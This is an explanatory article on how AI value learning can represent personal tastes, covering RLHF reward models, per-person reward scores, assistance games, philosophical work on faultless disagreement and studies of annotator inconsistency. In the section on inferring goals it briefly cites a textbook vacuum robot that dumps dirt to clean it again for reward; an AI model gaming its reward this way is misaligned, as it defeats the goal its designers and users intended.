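# How AI systems can represent personal tastes and other subjective preferences

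## Value learning, and why a preference must be tied to a person

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour or judgments, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Much of what people want is a matter of taste, meaning that two people can disagree about it without either being mistaken. They might disagree, for example, about how long a reply should be or whether a joke is funny. A system that learns from human judgments can treat "A is better than B" as a fact about A and B, or as a fact about the person who said it. Designers of language models (the systems that produce text in chatbots) usually take the first option, mostly by default, but it is the wrong one for matters of taste.

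### Inferring goals instead of writing them down

AI researchers have mostly worked within what the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model: they choose a fixed objective and build a machine to optimise it. This works well in chess, where winning is easy to define, but badly when the written objective only resembles the one people had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

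Many everyday goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write its reward as a formula over its sensor readings, but almost anyone can look at the pan and judge the result. Value learning relies on people's ability to recognise good results that they can't specify. The LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Value Learning* traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who suggested giving a machine a pool of possible goals, each with a probability, and letting it revise the probabilities as it interacts with the world.

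*Ambitious vs Narrow Value Learning* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes a range in how much a system might learn about a person's preferences. At the ambitious end, it learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. At the narrow end, it learns that she wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or a bug fixed without introducing new ones. The ambitious aim requires answers to questions about which people are unsure and often inconsistent, and Christiano doubts that a unified "what I want" exists in many of these cases. The narrow aim is a problem for very capable machines, which will eventually make plans that go far beyond fixing errors their users could spot. He still thinks the narrow aim can achieve more than it seems to, because "staying in control of the AI systems I use" is a fairly clear short-term goal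 that a machine could learn to respect.

Rohin Shah draws a slightly different line between ambitious and narrow value learning. In *What Is Ambitious Value Learning?* (2018), he describes the ambitious project as trying to *define* good behaviour by learning an explicit utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that captures "what humans care about", assuming unlimited data and computing power. Narrow value learning, he explains in *What Is Narrow Value Learning?* (2019), only has to produce good behaviour in some domain, which might be as small as one person's taste in food or as wide as her life goals. He considers nearly all practical work on learning preferences to be narrow.

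### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The best-known practical method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to modern neural networks in 2017, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the one they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to score clips so that the preferred ones tended to score higher. The agent then trained by trial and error to raise that score. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula.

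The procedure is much the same for language models. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and imitate some good example answers. Annotators, people who judge the model's responses for training, then see a prompt with two replies and mark the better one. In the tutorial's example, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred reply suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date, and the rejected one suggests telling the professor you were busy.

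To turn such choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of reply A. Then the chance that an annotator picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions, and the data cannot determine the scores themselves without a reference point.

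The last step trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as (the reference model). Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution, which multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the reply's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. It relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula, so what follows also applies to it.

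The standard derivation of the formula assumes a single decision maker who perceives the true score of each option plus some random noise, and picks whichever looks higher at that moment. Christiano and colleagues also assume that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, to allow for mistakes. Both assumptions are reasonable for one person whose judgment varies or who sometimes makes mistakes. But when the choices come from many people, the noise term also has to account for every lasting difference between them, so the fitting procedure treats someone who reliably prefers the lower-scored reply as someone who keeps making errors.

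### A score for the reply, or a score for the reply and the person

The usual reward model computes a score r(x), where x is a prompt together with a reply. This score doesn't depend on who is judging. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a poor design wherever people are likely to disagree. They instead develop a score r(x, i) that also depends on the individual, i.

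"Ann prefers A" is a fact about Ann, which a system can learn, check against her next choice and be wrong about. If the question is one of taste, "A is better" may not be a fact at all, and then r(x) can only estimate some blend of the preferences of the people who happened to answer. Zeng and colleagues write that the polite reply to the professor "clearly" aligns with human values of politeness and professionalism. Most annotators would presumably agree, but a student on joking terms with her professor might still want the blunt version, and she would not be mistaken about the two replies.

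Tying a preference to its owner also helps keep a robot from adopting the preference as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and infers that she wants coffee. The robot should learn that this person wants coffee and act on that for her benefit, rather than start wanting coffee itself.

Dropping the index i, which identifies the person, can hide strong preferences even when there are only two people. Suppose that, for replies with the same content, Ann scores the short one 3 higher than the long one, while Ben scores it 3 lower. Each of them judges 100 pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Ann picks the short reply about 95 times and Ben about 5 times. If their judgments are pooled without names, the data contain 100 choices for short and 100 for long, and the only score difference that fits this even split is zero.

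| | Picks short | Picks long | Fitted gap, short minus long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann alone | 95 | 5 | about +3 |
| Ben alone | 5 | 95 | about −3 |
| Pooled | 100 | 100 | 0 |

So the reward model treats length as something that does not matter, when it matters a great deal to both of the people who supplied the data. Now replace them with Cal and Dee, who really are indifferent to length and choose at random. They too produce roughly 100 choices each way. The pooled data are the same, and no amount of further data of this kind would separate the two situations, since a million comparisons from people like Ann and Ben would split just as evenly. (With more Anns than Bens the fitted gap would show a mild liking for short replies that neither of them has, because a pooled score follows average opinion.)

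With a gap of zero, training has no effect on reply length. If the reference model gave the long version 80% of the time, it will still do so after training on the pooled score, which suits Ben fairly well and Ann badly, though nobody decided to favour Ben. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, makes the general point that the choice of reference model helps determine whose preferences count for more. With personal scores and β set to 1, by the same calculation, the model would give Ann the short version about 83% of the time and Ben the long one about 99% of the time.

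For this remedy, Barreto and colleagues require only that each comparison carry a label for the rater, which need not identify the person. They note that this information already exists when the data are collected. When people agree, r(x, i) is the same for every i, so the simpler r(x) would be enough. Barreto and colleagues show that the more flexible model may then need more examples to reach the same accuracy. A label for Ann also provides no information about a user who has never rated anything.

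An ordinary reward model r(x) can account for a person's tastes if the input x describes them. If Ann writes "keep it brief" in her prompt, the model can learn that short replies to *that* prompt score well. Much everyday adaptation to users happens this way. It puts information about the person i inside x, so it works only for tastes people think to state. An annotator's unstated taste is still hidden from the reward model.

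### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors made the person part of the problem in the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. A human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability distribution over it and has to learn more from what the human does.

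In their example, a human wants paperclips and staples in some proportion. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the machine watches, and then it makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. If she ignored the machine, she would make two staples. A machine that began with every θ equally likely, and assumed she was simply making what she valued most, would then estimate θ at 0.25 on average and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but a machine that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. This gives her an incentive to teach and the machine an incentive to learn, although nobody programmed either as a goal.

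Someone who asks for a reply without mentioning length might be an Ann or a Ben. In this game, a machine that is uncertain which has a reason to ask, or to watch how the person reacts to its first reply. A pooled reward model with a gap of zero provides no such reason, because the answer would make no difference under its scores. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make the related argument in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF discourages clarifying questions by rewarding single replies for high ratings.

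For years, researchers could solve only toy versions of assistance games because larger ones required too much computation. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible goals the player had in mind. Working with a simulated player, it cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158 while the pair finished more of the house (80% against 71% for the player alone). It also reduced the work of real players and responded to corrections. When a player broke one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the rest of the row. This is encouraging, but a Minecraft house is much more clearly defined than a person's taste in prose. There are also theoretical limits, which Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance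 Games*. They consider repeated play in which the preference can differ from round to round, and prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63% of what the best pair of strategies would achieve.

The original game has only one human, and her θ is fixed, which sets aside whether it means what she wants now or what she would want after reflection. In a passage from his 2019 book, quoted by Gardels in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell addresses the case of many people by suggesting that machines could in principle learn billions of separate predictive models, one for each person on Earth, while treating every prediction as uncertain. This would give each person an index i, but it would not settle what to do when a single action affects several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020)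 extends the game to many humans with differing payoffs. The impossibility theorems of voting theory then begin to apply, so people may gain by misrepresenting what they want, which makes their preferences harder to learn.

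## Telling matters of taste from matters of fact

Ann and Ben disagree about reply length because their tastes differ. Annotators also disagree when one of them misclicks, when the instructions are vague, or when the text is ambiguous. A personal score is the right remedy only when people differ in taste or values. If Ben misread the question, a system that learns to predict his misreadings doesn't help him. So a developer needs some idea of why people disagreed before she ties a judgment to the person who made it.

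### Why annotators disagree

The simplest cause of disagreement between annotators is error, such as clicking the wrong button, losing concentration or misunderstanding the instructions. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) count these as invalid reasons for a label, and think better training, guidelines and interfaces can often reduce them.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes three other causes, taken from a 2015 framework by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty. Sometimes the task is unclear. One annotator labelling the names in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided" may mark Berlin as a place and another as an organisation, because the city's name stands for a government and the instructions don't cover that. Sometimes the task is clear but the input is ambiguous. A post containing a slur might be hate speech,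 or its author might belong to the group in question and be reclaiming the word. Annotators who can't see who wrote it have to guess. Sometimes people understand both the task and the input but still judge differently. The statement "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers are a group that hate speech can target.

A developer can throw out the misclick, add a rule about city names and show annotators who wrote the post. None of this would settle the question about boomers. Yet in a dataset that stores only the choices, all four cases might look like the same 60–40 split, and a pooled Bradley-Terry model treats every one of them as random noise. That is a fair description only of the misclick. (Asking the same person twice can expose some slips, although answers can be unstable for other reasons too.)

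### Ambiguity and polyphony

Using examples from hate speech detection, Khurana and colleagues sort individual inputs along two dimensions. An input is *ambiguous* if it lacks information that people need to interpret it. It is *polyphonic* if people can reach different valid judgments about it, and *monophonic* if only one judgment is valid. Ambiguous and unambiguous inputs can each be polyphonic or monophonic, so there are four combinations.

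| | Monophonic | Polyphonic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | A call to exclude a group from society, with a slur. The model should just give the answer. | "I hate boomers." The model should capture the different views and what gives rise to them. |
| Ambiguous | A threat to "take out" someone or something, where the insulting word could refer to a woman or a dog. The model should identify the possible readings. | "Wow, they are such a great community", which may be sarcastic. The model should work out what needs clarifying and also capture the different views. |

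A system needs to know more about the text or the situation when an input is ambiguous, and more about the person judging when it is polyphonic. The boundary between the two cases depends on what counts as part of the input. "Is this reply too long?" is polyphonic, but "Is this reply too long for Ann?" may have a single right answer. A designer who puts a description of the reader into the prompt in effect turns polyphony into missing information that the system can ask for.

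Khurana and colleagues scanned 64 papers on models meant to handle subjective judgments to see how researchers test for these abilities. Most measured how accurately a model predicts people's judgments. None explicitly tested whether a model can tell which kind of subjectivity it is facing, although a few compared performance across kinds. Only one directly tested whether a model can recognise *why* an input is open to dispute. It asked the model to produce and recognise alternative readings in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. None studied how to convey subjectivity to users without spoiling their experience, as might happen if a model presented too many perspectives. Khurana and colleagues also found that researchers had studied ambiguity and polyphony separately and had not checked how a mistake about the source of a disagreement affects later predictions.

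The counts are approximate because the search was not exhaustive and a single author classified each paper, after the group had compared notes on a small sample. The gap still matters because a model could predict a 60–40 split perfectly without indicating whether the 40% misunderstood the text or held a different view of it. The right response to a user would be quite different in the two cases.

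### Faultless disagreement

Philosophers of language use a more demanding test for matters of taste, which is whether people can disagree about them faultlessly. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them, and it may be a mistake for either of them to change her mind. If they instead disagreed about whether a room contained 25 chairs, one of them would be mistaken.

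Disputes about taste can still involve ordinary mistakes. In another of Kölbel's examples, Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling, but perhaps only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. Similarly, an annotator who skimmed the longer of two replies may choose the reply that is worse by her own standards.

There is a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. Olivia thinks Matisse is better, and Felicity thinks he isn't. If he is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. The same argument applies to disagreements about chairs, sardines or jokes, so anyone who thinks faultless disagreement is possible in matters of taste has to explain where the argument goes wrong.

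*Contextualists* say that Olivia and Felicity only appear to contradict each other. On the simplest version of this view, "this is tasty" means roughly "this tastes good to me", so it expresses a different claim depending on who says it. This explains why liking a food is enough to justify calling it tasty, but it leaves no disagreement between the two speakers. *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (Lasersohn, 2005) compares two conversations. If John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary replies "No, I'm not a doctor", her "no" makes no sense, because they are talking about different people. If he says the chili is tasty and she replies that it isn't, her "no" is natural, even though contextualism treats the two conversations alike.

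Some disagreements are hard to explain if "tasty" or "fun" refers to the tastes of a whole group, as a contextualist could say. Suppose Mary gets off a roller coaster and says it wasn't fun, and John insists that it was. If "fun" meant fun for both of them, John would be claiming to know Mary's experience better than she does. If it meant fun for most people like them, he could win the argument with a survey, which also seems wrong. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, adds that people can disagree without being in the same conversation. At ten he used to say that fish sticks were delicious. He now says they aren't, and he takes himself to disagree with the boy he was.

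*Relativists* such as Kölbel, Lasersohn and MacFarlane accept that Olivia and Felicity contradict each other, but hold that truth depends on perspective. On this view, the two are considering the same claim, which is true by Olivia's standards and false by Felicity's. Kölbel revises the principle behind the short argument to say that it is a mistake to believe something that is untrue *from your own perspective*, which neither of them has done.

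The difficulty for relativists is explaining what remains of the disagreement. MacFarlane shows that accepting and rejecting the same claim isn't enough to disagree. If a claim's truth value can change over time, I can accept "Joe is sitting" at two o'clock and you can reject it at three without our disagreeing. In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), he answers that two people disagree about licorice because their beliefs can't both be accurate as judged from any single standpoint, though each can be accurate from the standpoint of the person who holds it. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* objects that this sort of disagreement never gives either party a rational reason to revise a belief, which ordinary disagreements sometimes do.

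That seems a serious cost if the relativist wants disagreement about licorice to be like disagreement about chairs. For someone designing a value learner, however, it is close to the feature that matters. MacFarlane observes that if other people report seeing red where you saw green, you begin to doubt the lighting or your eyes. If they dislike a food you find tasty, you generally don't doubt that it is tasty. So Ben's choices can be evidence that Ann misread a fact, but on a pure matter of taste they don't show that she is wrong about what she likes. (They may still help to predict her choices, if people like Ben tend to resemble people like Ann.)

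Contextualists include the person in what the sentence means, and relativists include her in the standard for judging it. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* describes a literature in which the same cases serve as evidence both for and against each account. The developer doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle the question, because on both accounts a score for "tasty" has to depend on the person as well as on the food.

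### Whether moral judgments resemble taste

Many of the questions annotators may have to judge are harder to classify as taste or fact than questions about food, such as whether a chatbot should help someone tell a kind lie, or how bluntly it should criticise a religion. Kölbel lists moral value among the candidates for faultless disagreement, but takes most of his examples from taste because the intuition that neither side is mistaken is strongest there. Lasersohn deliberately leaves the status of "good" open. The way people argue about morality doesn't settle the matter. They give reasons for their views and call their opponents mistaken, much as they do about facts, but some moral disputes seem to persist even when both sides accept the same facts.

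Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. This would help explain why people argue about morality and why they think a whole society can be wrong about something like slavery. It is less clear how realists can explain lasting disagreement between careful people. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that realism can allow for such disagreement to be faultless if "faultless" is understood epistemically, as describing how people came to their beliefs. Two people might both have reasoned well from their evidence, even though one reached a false conclusion. MacFarlane makes the same point about the age of the earth, where misleading evidence can justify a false belief.

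Kölbel finds this sort of answer puzzling for taste, because it's unclear how one of two people could end up with a false belief if both are fully informed and reason flawlessly. The objection seems weaker for morality, where few people could claim to have considered everything relevant to, say, the treatment of animals. It also shows why we should be careful with an inference Cohnitz and Marques describe in *Disagreements*, from faultless disagreement about a subject to the absence of objective truths about it. The inference is plausible if "faultless" means that nobody has got anything wrong, but it fails if the word only means that nobody reasoned badly.

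Subjectivists think that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. In one common version, what a person has reason to do depends on what she would value after more information and reflection. This view fits the close connection between people's moral views and what moves them to act, and subjectivists don't have to explain how people could detect moral facts that are independent of everyone's attitudes. But it also implies that if two people would still disagree after such reflection, no further standard makes either of them right, even if one has values the rest of us find appalling. An annotator's snap judgment can still be wrong under subjectivism, because she may misunderstand the case or give an answer she would reject after thinking about it.

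Suppose 70% of annotators approve of a reply that helps with the kind lie and 30% don't, and that all of them understood the situation. If realism is true and the question has one right answer, their votes are something like readings from unreliable instruments. A single score r(x) is then the right kind of target, and pooling votes helps to the extent that annotators make independent mistakes. Pooling doesn't correct a prejudice that most of them share, and another million votes from the same population would just make the system more confident in it. A realist should therefore care about annotators' reasons and how well informed they are, as well as how many agree.

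If subjectivism is true, there may be no single right score for the average to approach. The 70% and the 30% have told the system about two sets of values, and it needs r(x, i) to represent them, preferably based on what each person would think after reflection. The developer must then decide openly whose values to follow when one action affects both groups. (If everyone's values would converge after reflection, r(x, i) would be the same for all of them and the two views would recommend much the same system.)

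Since the dispute is unlikely to end soon, it seems sensible to record who made each judgment. A realist can use this record to find unreliable annotators and can still average the judgments later, whereas a subjectivist who receives only the average can't recover the individual judgments. But if realism is true, a system that *acts* on personal moral scores will sometimes go along with a user's moral mistake.

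### From one correct label to human label variation

Language researchers long treated every item as having one correct label. Xu and colleagues trace this to early work on narrow tasks such as identifying parts of speech, where experts supplied a "gold" label and researchers regarded disagreement as error. Disagreement became much more common when developers turned to paid crowd workers and to subjects like hate speech. They usually collected several labels for each item and kept only the majority's choice.

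Aroyo and Welty, among others, argued that some of this disagreement was legitimate. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the term *human label variation* for cases in which several labels are plausible. Khurana and colleagues explain that the older word, "disagreement", can suggest that somebody must be wrong. Researchers had found systematic differences before Plank's proposal, even in judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, a question they had once considered objective.

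Annotators also often disagree in preference data for language models. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhang and others of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements looked like pure annotation error. If that is typical, a developer who treats disagreement as noise is usually wrong. Yet the major public datasets either use one annotator per item or merge several annotators' answers into one. HelpSteer2's creators first released only the average of five annotators' scores and published the individual scores later.

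Plank and her co-authors describe a shift from treating variation as noise to treating it as a useful signal. They argue that researchers should now go further and preserve it as an end in itself, or *Selbstzweck*. This is a moral position, and they don't offer an experiment to support it. A developer could reject it and still accept their practical advice to recruit annotators as carefully as survey respondents, publish each person's judgments, and combine pairwise choices with ratings and other kinds of feedback. They acknowledge that this costs more. Preserving every label also preserves errors such as misclicks, which they acknowledge remain difficult to separate from real variation.

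### What Malaysian annotators accepted

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how much is lost when developers keep only the most popular reply. It opens with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A system trained to give a single answer might learn only one of these dates.

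The question could refer to either of two events, so the two dates are not rival opinions, and a helpful reply could mention both. This shows why the source of a disagreement matters. Which date marks the true beginning of the country may be a polyphonic question, particularly for someone from Sabah or Sarawak.

Chua and colleagues collected almost 693,000 snippets of text from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts. They used recurring topics in the snippets to generate prompts on sensitive local matters, such as showing solidarity with Gaza at work or using Malay in a private company. Language models wrote three replies to each prompt. Three randomly assigned participants then marked each reply as acceptable or unacceptable and briefly explained why. They could accept all of the replies or none. After filtering, the data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts, with 321 judgments of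 prompts and 963 ratings of individual replies.

For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Only 21 prompts had exactly one, and one had none. Participants accepted more than one reply in 225 of the 321 judgments. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three accepted a reply offering practical advice. Picking that reply as the single winner would discard another that two of them also accepted, which interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

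The choice of counting method also changed which replies looked popular:

| Reply | Prompts where it was the single winner | Prompts where a majority accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 57 | 79 |
| B | 36 | 80 |
| C | 14 | 73 |

Reply C looks marginal in the first column but almost as widely accepted as the others in the second. Some of A's lead may be an artefact of how the researchers broke ties, because the count assigns a single winner even to the 44 prompts with a tie for first place. B received more acceptances than A overall, 220 against 212.

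The 79% figure should also be compared with what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies, or about 65%. If they had instead judged replies at random, with a 65% chance of accepting each one, any given reply would win a majority about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have at least two such replies. That is almost exactly what Chua and colleagues found. Their stricter count, of prompts where all three participants accepted more than one reply, came to 21%, against roughly 18% by chance. So the 79% figure mostly reflects how willing people were to accept replies, and it can't show by itself that they shared a hidden consensus about particular ones.

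The study's participants usually accepted more than one reply when they were free to do so. A method that forces annotators to pick a winner would have hidden this. But someone can find two replies acceptable and still strongly prefer one, and Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model to see what it would learn. An ordinary reward model scores every reply, so a close runner-up can still get a high score.

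The sample is also very small. Of 44 people selected to cover Malaysia's main ethnic groups and a range of ages, 20 remained in the final data, and some age groups had only one member. Chua and colleagues do not claim to estimate how common the pattern is in Malaysia. They suggest that 79% is probably a lower bound, because random assignment may have sent regional questions to people from elsewhere. But the result is so close to the coin-toss figure that there is little basis for saying which way a better-matched sample would move it. The participants' written explanations may be more useful than the counts, since they could help distinguish someone who misread a reply from someone who understood it and disagreed.

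## Whether human feedback records real preferences

Sorting disagreements into slips, ambiguities and differences of taste assumes that each annotator has a view. Some don't, and answer only because the task requires an answer. Others have a preference that poorly reflects what they value, like someone who picks the shorter reply because she is in a hurry.

### Answering without an opinion

People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same questions months apart, their answers on several political issues were close to random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can substantially change the distribution of answers.

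*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers who use RLHF have neglected this research, and have worked on better ways to combine annotators' preferences without checking that the answers were preferences at all. The worry is more serious when someone has to judge whether a reply is politically neutral, or how harmful a request is, and has never thought about the question before. Most people can easily tell a correct reply from a garbled one, and would say the same next week, so the worry applies less to tasks like that.

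Purely random answers do limited damage. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer reply A firmly enough to pick it 95% of the time, while the other 40% have no preference and choose at random. A then wins 77% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of about 1.2, instead of the 2.9 it would get from the first group alone. The reward model underestimates how strong the preference is but still ranks the replies correctly. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this kind of error by assuming that 10% of answers were random. Answers that depend on something irrelevant, such as which reply came first, can do more harm, because the errors may not cancel out however many answers a developer collects.

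People sometimes construct a preference while answering instead of reporting a settled one. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people don't have a complete ranking of their options, and instead build a preference from whatever considerations come to mind. In 1971, he and Sarah Lichtenstein found in experiments that many people chose a gamble with a high chance of a modest win over a long shot at a bigger prize, yet put a higher price on the long shot. If annotators reversed their preferences in the same way, a developer would train the model towards one reply by asking them to choose between two, and towards the other by asking them to score each. People also respond differently to equivalent wordings, such as a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate".

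Constructed preferences still contain information. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that she may have a weak preference for A that is worth training on. The Bradley-Terry formula would score A 1.1 points higher than B. But an annotator who has no preference and always picks the reply on the left would produce the same result if A was on the left 75% of the time. A developer could estimate a separate error rate for each annotator, but that wouldn't show whether she had a weak preference or was just picking the reply on the left.

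Annotators can also have firm preferences about different things. When a developer asks which reply is more "helpful", one annotator may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for steps she can act on. Specialists in psychological measurement call this a failure of *measurement invariance*, because one question measures different things in different people. It resembles a difference in taste, but the developer may need a clearer question instead of a personal score. Testing each person for consistency won't reveal the problem, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" is perfectly consistent. Researchers have to interview annotators, or check whether particular questions work differently in different groups. (The distinction blurs when the annotator is also the user. Someone who reads "helpful" as "supportive" may well be revealing what kind of help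 she wants.)

### Whether annotators agree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories: genuine preferences, constructed preferences, non-attitudes, and measurement artefacts, which come from a confusing task or careless reading. To tell them apart, they propose checking whether a person gives the same answer when she sees an item again later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and when the options appear in a different order. They would also compare her answers to different items that involve the same value. They would use repetition mainly to detect non-attitudes and rewording mainly to detect constructed preferences.

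They tried the repetition test on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases where one person had rated the same reply, from the same model and to the same prompt, more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. They then classified the cases by hand.

| Category | Example | Cases | Proposed treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
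| Non-attitude | A standard reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that merely repeated the user's prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training, preserve differences between people |

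These examples are more informative than the counts. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the counts can't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings or thanks, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes. Some of these may have another explanation. One annotator scored a polite reply to thanks for advice at 100 and then 50, and may have been rating the conversation that led up to it.

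The ratings for the rewording test came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). Each of 100 people had rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 to 100, according to their own values. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline requests because they regard disagreement about such cases as information about people's perspectives. One request asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

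No annotator rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of requests with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged the requests in three of them to be equivalent. For these three pairs, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

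| Topic of the equivalent pair | Mean harm ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, individual annotators' swings were often large but nearly cancelled out in the average. For the reactor, the average itself moved by 15 points, which recruiting more annotators wouldn't fix. However, only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and someone could reasonably think that asking to increase a reactor's reactivity rapidly is worse than asking to maximise its power.

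The broader estimates of inconsistency are harder to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 36% of similar pairs in PluriHarms received ratings at least 15 points apart, but that figure includes the four pairs where the requests differed in ways that should affect the rating. One of those pairs contrasts a question about how a school records grades with a question about what personal details it keeps about pupils. For PRISM, they give a rate of 20% among 683 pairs in one place and 55% among almost 44,000 pairs in another, using the same similarity threshold. Annotators do seem to contradict themselves often, but the exact rate is uncertain.

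### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changes whether the majority judges a request harmful in 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Both figures probably overstate the effect.

Annotators in the more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than annotators in the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, the overall average lies midway between theirs, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

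The 18.6% figure comes from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority's verdict, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. These counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them. Even a change of 11% is large enough to matter to a developer who filters annotators for consistency.

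A bigger problem is how they measured inconsistency for this result. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as harm to children, rather than using repeated or reworded items. They then compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme and within random sets of prompts, and took low variation within a theme as a sign of stable preferences. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, and Li and colleagues had designed their collection to include such differences. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, from benign to clearly harmful, and then selected 150 prompts from across the range, mostly from the middle.

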